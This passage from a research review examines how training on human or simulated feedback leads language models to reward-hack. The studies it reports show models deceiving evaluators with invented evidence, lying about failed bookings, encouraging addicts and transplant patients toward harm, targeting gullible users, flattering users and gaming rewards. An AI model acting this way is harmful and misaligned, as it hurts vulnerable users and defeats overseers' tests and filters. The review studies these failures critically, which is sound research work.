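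The second task was to write programs. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers instead rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this stand-in because evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. A program counted as truly correct only if it passed all the tests, about 34 per problem. The stand-in matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another.

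Thirty-five people hired through Upwork judged the arguments, and ten university students judged the programs. They had three minutes per argument, with access to the passage, and ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether a reply came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
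|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on arguments and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so they weren't putting in less effort.

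After RLHF, the models argued consistently for their wrong answers, whereas before, a model might begin by defending one answer and end up defending the other. They also invented more plausible evidence. In one case, a trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while before RLHF they typically failed the first one.

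As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The team also tested a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had detected deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF.

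### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally set out to build on this work. (Carroll also led the 2023 paper on definitions of manipulation.) When they reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model, reward again rose and accuracy again fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

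The explanation was in the code, which cut each story off after a few hundred tokens during training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story. So the model being trained usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model lacked the information to check it. Making the argument more convincing was almost the only way to increase the reward. The original paper mentions neither limitation.

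They then fixed the set-up by giving both models the whole story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and having the model reason before choosing an answer. Reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to 50%.

In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so learning the task required the stories. But the reward hacking didn't return, so the new model or the new prompts were enough to remove it. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for it. They also counted a run as reward hacking only if reward rose while accuracy fell. A model whose accuracy stayed flat while its arguments became more persuasive would not meet that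 definition, and this is close to what Wen and colleagues had reported.

The rerun also has no human evaluators, so it can't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing as accuracy rose. People might have approved 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as in the original study. In that case, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from 24% to 20%. People would be misled less often overall but would miss a larger share of the remaining mistakes. Testing this would require a new human study.

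### The reply, and the programming result

Wen and colleagues answered in the forum version of the critique (December 2025). They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, because they had never prompted, fine-tuned or directly rewarded a model to deceive people. They wrote that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, since real evaluators don't have time to check a long text either. They added that cutting off inputs is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

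The point about hurried evaluators is reasonable for the reward model, but it is a weaker defence of hiding most of the story from the model being trained, because a developer who wants correct answers would normally supply the material needed to find them. The original paper called the pipeline standard, and its readers had no way of knowing about either choice.

The experiment may still be informative about a narrower situation. Some questions are too hard for the model to answer and for a rater to check, even with the full text available. Raters can then reward the model for an answer that only sounds right. Longer context windows have made it easy to avoid cutting stories off, but they don't help with a question about an unsettled medical treatment.

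The programming result seems more reliable, though nobody has rerun it with fixes. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. In the forum version, the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward came from two automatic tests chosen to imitate evaluators, not from human ratings. The result is therefore good evidence that training against a shallow check can produce work that gets past people who check in the same shallow way, but less direct evidence about RLHF with annotators.

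### How much this says about ordinary RLHF

Solid evidence shows that annotator feedback can reward misleading replies. Crowd workers sometimes preferred a well-written falsehood to the truth, and reward models gave higher scores to replies that endorsed the user's mistake on a sizeable minority of prompts. Chandna and colleagues accept that this incentive exists and that production systems have responded to it, but they attribute those cases to feedback from users rather than annotators.

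None of these experiments shows that a competently run pipeline with paid annotators makes a model better at misleading them overall. In the one available rerun, training mostly taught the model to answer correctly when it could find the right answer and the reward model could check it. The obvious next step would be to repeat the human study with complete stories and questions of increasing difficulty. If the theory is correct, evaluators should be fooled mainly on the hardest questions, where people also have the most reason to ask an AI for help.

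## What do models learn when simulated users supply the reward?

Unlike paid annotators, users who rate a chatbot's replies are the people it is advising, and it may remember their jobs, worries and earlier conversations. It would be unethical to test whether such a chatbot learns to persuade real addicts to relapse, so researchers have used language models to simulate users.

### Rounds of thumbs up and thumbs down

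Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to a new batch of simulated users, and a second language model estimated how each user would rate the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs down. They trained the model on both groups, then used the updated model in the next round.

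The training method was Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO. DPO needs two replies to the same prompt, while KTO needs only individual replies marked good or bad, like the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings companies receive. Each round trains on a fixed batch, but the rounds together form a loop, as the gym's monthly releases do.

The researchers built four settings, with 128,000 opening situations between them:

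| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A request for a table, room, flight or ticket, which the booking tool always fails to complete | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
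| Advice on actions | Doubts about whether to do something risky | Play down the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

In the first experiments, harmful replies could win every user's approval. The starting model behaved well except in some cases in the advice setting. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a chef who had survived a heroin overdose was tempted to use the drug before a food critic's visit, and the trained model said that using it was a great idea. In another, it told a couple that it had reserved their anniversary table at a restaurant whose reservation system was down.

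The models learned this even though safety training might have prevented it, since reinforcement learning rarely teaches a model to do what it almost never tries. KTO's only exploration came from the ordinary randomness of the model's replies, which was enough because a slightly more indulgent reply got a slightly better rating, making even more indulgent replies more likely. The habits also spread to other settings, and a model trained only in the advice setting also lied about bookings.

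### When the advice changes what the user does

The advice setting is the closest of the four to real-world reinforcement learning, because the user acts on the reply before the conversation ends. In one example, a simulated organ transplant patient asks whether they can safely skip one dose of their anti-rejection medicine. The trained chatbot suggests taking "a little break". A language model then estimates, on a five-point scale, how likely the patient is to skip the dose, and a random draw determines whether they do. If they skip it, the program tells the patient that the experience was good. The patient writes back that skipping the medicine felt liberating, the chatbot congratulates them, and the patient rates that reply too.

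Training credits the first reply with both ratings, because it selects whole conversations and learns from every reply in them. Suppose a cautious first reply gets a 7 and an encouraging one 6.5. Users who go ahead are in a good mood and give the second reply a 9, while the others give it a 7. If caution leads 20% of users to act and encouragement leads 80%, then

$$\text{cautious: } 7 + (0.2 \times 9 + 0.8 \times 7) = 14.4, \qquad \text{encouraging: } 6.5 + (0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 7) = 15.1$$

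Myopic training would compare 6.5 with 7 and make the encouraging reply less common. Crediting the reply with the later rating too makes it more common, so training rewards the model for changing what the patient does.

It is harder to tell how much this route mattered in the experiment. The instructions for the simulated rater described an emotional user who hates replies that refuse to engage, so an encouraging first reply may have scored better immediately. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and didn't produce much more harmful behaviour than one or two turns had. They think better methods for long conversations would make manipulation more effective, which is reasonable, but their results don't yet support it.

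The patient gives the rating after the action but before the harm. Organ rejection would take longer than two messages to become apparent, and nothing in the simulation would lower the score when it did.

### Treating 2% of users differently

Most people who tell a chatbot about an addiction probably don't want it to encourage the addiction. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of susceptible users, who rewarded encouragement, and users who preferred honest advice. Each conversation began with notes that the chatbot had supposedly kept about the user. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

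Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to behave properly with everyone else. The researchers tested one trained model twice with the same message from a man who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, but with different notes about him. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his honesty and offered to look for the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

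This targeting follows from the reward; no one designed it. Suppose an encouraging reply raises a susceptible user's rating by four points and lowers anyone else's by four. Encouragement then raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, the initial odds are 49 to 1 against any given user being susceptible, so the model needs a sign that is at least 49 times as common among susceptible users as among others, and the notes provided one.

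In further experiments, Williams and colleagues made the signs that a user was susceptible less obvious. The signs didn't need to have anything to do with gullibility. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes called people gullible. The word "gullible" may have made a safety-trained model more careful at first. Without any notes, and with only subtle differences between the users' messages, the model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but managed easily after two. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to tell the groups apart during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

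In all these further experiments, half the users were susceptible, so a weak hint was enough for encouragement to earn more reward on average. The evidence therefore covers susceptible users who are rare but clearly labelled and those who are common but only faintly labelled, but not those who are both rare and hard to recognise. In the 2025 version, Williams and colleagues added that targeting depends partly on how easily the model can identify susceptible users. A product that remembers months of conversations would have far more information about a user than two messages provide.

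The researchers also let a model trained with 10% susceptible users write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, yet only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do. Their training had never rewarded or even included written reasoning. However, such text may not reflect what produced the reply, and the prompt had pressed the model to keep explaining its motives. The finding still gives developers reason to doubt that a model will notice its own bad advice if it thinks first.

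### Why the usual tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a standard test for toxic language and two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, which measure how much a user's opinion changes the model's answers and feedback. The toxicity score is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions is toxic.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
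|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests detected some of the misbehavior. Two scores rose noticeably for the therapy model trained only with susceptible users, and for the politics model. But the model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the untrained model, and so did the model that encouraged people to take risks. The test questions contain no notes about gullible users and no failed bookings, so they don't create the conditions in which these models misbehave. To detect the misbehavior, someone would have to test the models in situations like those they trained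 on, which usually only the developer knows.

### Safety data and filters

To keep teaching the model good behaviour while it learned from users, the researchers mixed in examples from two public safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harmful replies, but it improved all three test scores, as the fourth row of the table shows. A developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked. The likely reason is that a model can learn to behave well on ordinary requests while still behaving badly with users whose notes contain the right cue.

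Williams and colleagues then tried using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tested a plain instruction to look for harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

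In the booking setting, the filter changed the kind of deception. It removed conversations in which the model lied about a booking, and the model stopped lying and began to talk people out of booking instead. One user, for example, wanted a film festival pass but worried about reading subtitles. When the booking tool failed, the model didn't mention the failure, agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter let many of these replies through, even though it had access to the error message and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

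The filter had in effect become part of the reward, because training now favoured replies that the user rated highly and the filter accepted. An honest report of the error annoyed the user, and a lie that pleased the user failed the filter, but changing the subject could avoid both problems.

The therapy and politics results are more puzzling because the filter caught most of the harmful conversations and the model still became harmful. It had learned from borderline replies that passed the filter, then went further in the same direction when it wrote new ones. Filtering the training data therefore doesn't limit what the trained model will do.

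### Rating the advice after the purchase

The filter is meant to catch bad replies that users like. Liang and colleagues' hindsight method asks for the rating later, which is meant to change what users like. The training results behind their shopping experiment show how much approval can differ from real benefit.

Liang and colleagues scored the real benefit to each shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. They put the simulated shoppers' ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the results were:

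| Training | Shoppers' rating | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, rated immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, rated after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, rated immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, rated after a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A score of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something without the feature they needed, and they were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. Anyone choosing between these assistants by their ratings would pick the worst one. With immediate ratings, PPO also did more harm than DPO, which fits the earlier evidence that online training is better at finding whatever its judge rewards.

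In the study with 200 people, the real benefit averaged −0.16 with the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 0.43 with the other assistant. The shoppers read replies that the researchers had generated in advance, and each made a single decision, so the study tested finished assistants rather than training on people in real time.

The delayed rating worked even when the simulated outcomes were fairly crude. Liang and colleagues had used a model with 70 billion parameters to simulate them. When the small assistant's own underlying model simulated them instead, the real benefit after PPO was still 0.12, because sales talk can't influence even a poor simulation.

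*Machine Bullshit*, a related paper from the same group, examines how training on immediate approval affects how much a model's statements depend on the truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for statements that people make without regard to whether they are true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the product data didn't specify whether a television could play 3D films, but the assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that it could. If customers reward "yes" whatever the data contain, training doesn't encourage the model to base its answer on the data.

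*Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces an index of this indifference and a benchmark of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant. It reports that RLHF made the problem significantly worse. It sorts the behaviour into empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Having the models reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering. Paltering is especially awkward for developers because a filter that checks each statement for accuracy would not catch it.

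### Does waiting for the outcome cure the problem?

When users rate an assistant after seeing the outcome, it is no longer rewarded for raising false hopes that the outcome disappoints. Users can still be left with other false beliefs, as in a failure case that Liang and colleagues report. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, as cheaply as possible. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended a suitable one for $950 and left out another suitable one for $770. The customer bought the first, found that its racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. This purchase still scores 0.81 on the researchers' measure, far better than if the customer had been lied to. But the shoppers learned only about the product they had bought, so their ratings couldn't penalise the assistant for hiding a better deal. When the researchers revealed full details of every product before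 asking for a rating, satisfaction and real benefit matched more closely. Outside a simulation, people rarely learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

The length of the wait matters too. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees *N* steps of consequences, the comparison between two replies can differ from the true long-run comparison by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{\,N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

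where γ is the discount factor and the other terms are the best and worst that can happen in one step. If a step is a day, γ is 0.9 and each day's welfare lies between 0 and 1, the possible error is 9 with no wait, about 1.1 after 20 days and 0.05 after 50. The error does vanish eventually, but a short wait guarantees little. The transplant patient who felt liberated on the first day was rating in hindsight as well, and the rating rewarded the advice to skip the medicine.

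The proof also assumes that raters can see what happened. *Learning through Discernment*, from November 2026, tested what happens when they can't. It trained small models each night on the day's work, using a separate judge model to infer from simulated users' reactions which attempts had gone well. In customer-service tasks where customers couldn't see whether their request had gone through, the judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it chose as good examples were failures for which the customer had said thank you. In a shopping task, an earlier version of the judge misclassified polite resignation as success, and three of five training runs collapsed after the first night. Across 97 runs of the shopping task, those trained on a larger share of failures tended to end up performing worse (rank correlation −0.81).

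None of those models needed to manipulate anybody. The customers thanked the assistant out of politeness, and training would have reinforced whatever it did beforehand. So waiting doesn't help with errors that the customer never discovers, and it can bring back the multi-step incentives that MONA was designed to remove.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

The simulated users described so far rated one assistant at a time. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two messages compete for an audience. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who read two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the winning messages. A second method also trained them to predict what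 the audience had thought of each message, and models trained this way usually won more often.

The prompts told the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm before and after training, and the second method gave these results:

| | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** contests won against the untrained model | 50.5% | 55.9% |
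| Misleading product claims | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections:** contests won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media:** contests won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten harm rates rose. El and Zou's headline figures are relative increases, which sound much larger. For example, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. This increase is the clearest result in the study, and it held up each time the checker reviewed the posts. In one case, the trained model raised a bombing's death toll from 78 in the news story to 80.

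The evidence on sales is much weaker. El and Zou report a 14% rise in misleading claims by Llama, but the whole increase comes from one of the checker's three passes over the pitches. On the other two, it flagged exactly the same share for the trained and untrained models. Some of the headline results also pair figures from different training runs. The summary sets a 4.9% gain in votes beside 22.3% more disinformation, but the vote gain was Llama's and the disinformation increase was Qwen's, from a run that gained only 2.4 percentage points in votes.

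The researchers repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, education and income instead of biographies. The models won about as often or more often. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric increased again, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Llama's social media posts had already become more accurate with the first audience. Success and deception can rise together, but whether they do depends on the audience and on how the model behaved before training.

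People also judged the sales pitches. They preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly what the simulated audience had predicted. This is good evidence that skill at persuading simulated shoppers carries over to real ones. It is only weak evidence that deception made the pitches more persuasive, because misleading claims became more common by just a third of a percentage point or so. If the checker caught most of the misleading pitches, the increase would explain less than 0.2 points of the six-point gain, even if each additional one had turned an even contest into a certain win. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing.

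### How far to trust simulated users

The easiest criticism of Williams and colleagues is that they built the exploitable users themselves. In the instructions for rating replies to a susceptible overspender, they wrote that this user would like the chatbot "to affirm their decision to overspend". In those for the booking setting, they wrote that the user doesn't like errors. They even told the booking assistant that users wouldn't know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. Given this reward, it is unsurprising that encouraging overspending and hiding errors scored well.

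The experiments can still show how training on such a reward changes a model. Within a few rounds, it overrode the model's earlier safety training. The model also learned to target a small group of users, passed standard tests and adapted to a filter. The instructions to the simulated users didn't guarantee any of these results. The experiments can't show how many real people would reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their simulation are unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of such people would be enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. Their argument also requires the model to be able to recognise that minority, so it is an important gap that the experiments didn't test a small group identifiable only by faint signs.

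Simulated shoppers have done well when researchers compared them with people. In each of ten scenarios from Liang and colleagues, a majority of 30 participants preferred the same assistant as the simulated customer. But there is no comparable check on the simulated therapy users, and choosing a television is very different from being tempted to relapse. Williams and colleagues cited Wen and colleagues' human study as support, but we can learn little about people seeking advice from a study of reading comprehension and programming, even setting aside the doubts raised by the later rerun.

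Real feedback is also sparser. Most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, whereas the simulation scored every reply before picking out the extremes. Fewer ratings should slow learning, and could also give a minority more influence if the people who rate are those with the strongest feelings. Suppose 2% of users are delighted by harmful replies and nobody else feels strongly. If a developer trains on the best-rated sixteenth of all conversations, that 2% could supply up to 32% of the examples treated as good.

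The models were also small. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 at sizes up to 27 billion parameters, the largest size trained in any of these experiments, though they tuned the training less carefully. The 2026 work on nightly learning used models with only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. A more capable model should be better at working out from a few messages who is susceptible, which would increase the reward from targeting a rare group. It could also provide a better filter, one that detects when a chatbot starts talking about subtitles because the booking failed.

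## What happened when real people's reactions became the reward?

Companies that run chatbots don't need to simulate users, because real users answer each reply, rate it or leave. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to use these reactions, on a Chai Research app where people talk to characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures.

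### Keeping people in the conversation

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. For each user message, GPT-J produced four possible replies. A small reward model estimated how likely each was to keep the user talking, and the app showed the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-*n* sampling, left the chatbot itself unchanged. The reward model had been trained on users' past behaviour, with a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send enough further messages.

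Conversations became up to 70% longer. In a separate test, new users spent thirty days with one of three reward models or with none:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three rewards, the one that prolonged conversations the most brought back the fewest people. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points, so the last two rows may not differ. A reply can hold someone's attention without giving them a reason to return later, so it matters which reaction is used as the reward.

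Irvine and colleagues also tried star ratings, 84% of which were the maximum of four stars. Selecting replies likely to get four stars hardly affected conversation length, while selecting replies likely to get at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9% or 10%. Low ratings seem to provide most of the information when most ratings are the maximum.

The team judged success by conversation length, retention, star ratings and how often users asked for a different reply. These measures would improve if the characters became better company, but they could also improve if lonely people came to depend on the characters, and the team could not use the measures to tell which was happening.

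### Training for hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta changed the model itself. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About one reply in a thousand gets one.

The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with user retention. When a new user's share of replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. The link may not be causal, because a cheerful person may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

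A reward model learned to predict hearts from a million past replies. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In every version, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers randomly assigned real users to the three versions.

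| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many.

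Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages don't mean much because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The differences between scores are easier to interpret, and they show a noticeable but not severe loss. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that about 56% of the time, annotators would prefer a reply from the version with no weight on hearts to one from the version with the most weight on them.

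The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often give a heart as a conversation ends, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model could not distinguish farewells that earned a heart from those that merely came when people give hearts, so training favoured farewells. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the most weight on hearts said goodbye turn after turn. Another high-scoring reply answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as before.

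The change in tone deserves more attention than the needless goodbyes, which are easy to notice and probably don't mislead anyone. Replies became more cheerful, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so training on its score did little to favor true consolations over false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

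The reward based on users' reactions was also biased against proper refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering such examples out of the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Training therefore depended heavily on the annotators' rewards, and reducing their weight too far would leave less to limit the influence of users' reactions.

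### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened to ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it, that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including the new reward signal from users' ratings and better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. The memory feature also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

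Changes that each pass a test on their own could still fail when combined. Suppose the original mix of rewards gives a candid reply 0.5 more than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.2 in favour of flattery. After any one change, the candid reply still leads by 0.3. With β at 0.1, ideal training would then multiply the odds of candour over flattery by about 20. After all three changes, the flattering reply leads by 0.1, and training would instead multiply the odds of flattery over candour by about 2.7.

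These numbers are invented, and OpenAI didn't publish the real ones. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The episode is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but not that they caused it alone. The update may have given the ratings a bigger role rather than introduced them, since OpenAI's first, shorter account describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how the company normally shapes its models.

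Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test liked it. None of the expert testers explicitly reported sycophancy, though some were concerned about the model's tone and style or thought the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. It decided to release the update based on the users' positive response, and later described this as the wrong decision.

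The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too, so a model that has learned to flatter will look like an improvement. The testers' unease was useful because they were judging the model's character, not just whether they had enjoyed a reply.

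By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI wrote that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and sometimes let volunteers try new models early.

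### A coding assistant with a new version every five hours

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions almost continuously. The company calls this real-time reinforcement learning, and Jackson and colleagues describe it in a March 2026 post. In each cycle, Cursor records how people respond to the current version of Composer, turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, adjusts the model's parameters and tests the updated model for regressions. If the tests go well, users get the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

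Because of this speed, the reactions nearly always concern the version of the model that Cursor is about to update. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the rewards are so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the trained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the drop in dissatisfied messages. On Chai's app, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. An edit can stay in the code because it works or because nobody has noticed a bug yet, particularly since most feedback arrives within an hour.

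Composer learned two ways to cheat during training. One involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away any example that contained an invalid call. On tasks that Composer was likely to get wrong, training therefore made failed attempts less likely but not invalid calls, so invalid calls replaced some of the real attempts. Cursor fixed this by keeping invalid calls in the data as bad examples.

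The other method was to ask questions instead of editing. Part of the reward came from Composer's edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one scores −1 and a question scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good scores −0.2 on average, so asking scores higher. Asking can be the right choice when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues explain that the pressure to ask questions never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, and that without a correction the model would have edited far less. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

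Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives models more opportunities to cheat but also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and are "less forgiving". Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

The whole difficulty with that argument is whether its "if" condition holds. The two examples also don't clearly support the claim about users. The broken calls went unpenalised because of how Cursor processed its data, and the company says its own monitoring caught the needless questions. The questions presumably irritated some users, but training favoured the questions anyway.

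Users are more likely to expose cheating when they can see the damage, as when a program crashes. Someone who gets bad advice about a marriage may never find out that it was bad. Users did help to expose GPT-4o's flattery, but only after the model was released, and OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up. Users' ratings had also probably made the flattery worse.

Cursor expects coding agents to work alone for longer, reporting back every few hours or less often. User feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would be judging finished work. The company is also exploring versions for particular organisations. Training on one firm's programmers could teach a model their conventions, but also what they usually fail to check. In the simulations with susceptible users, models had learned the weaknesses of a much smaller group.

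### Rewarding changes of opinion

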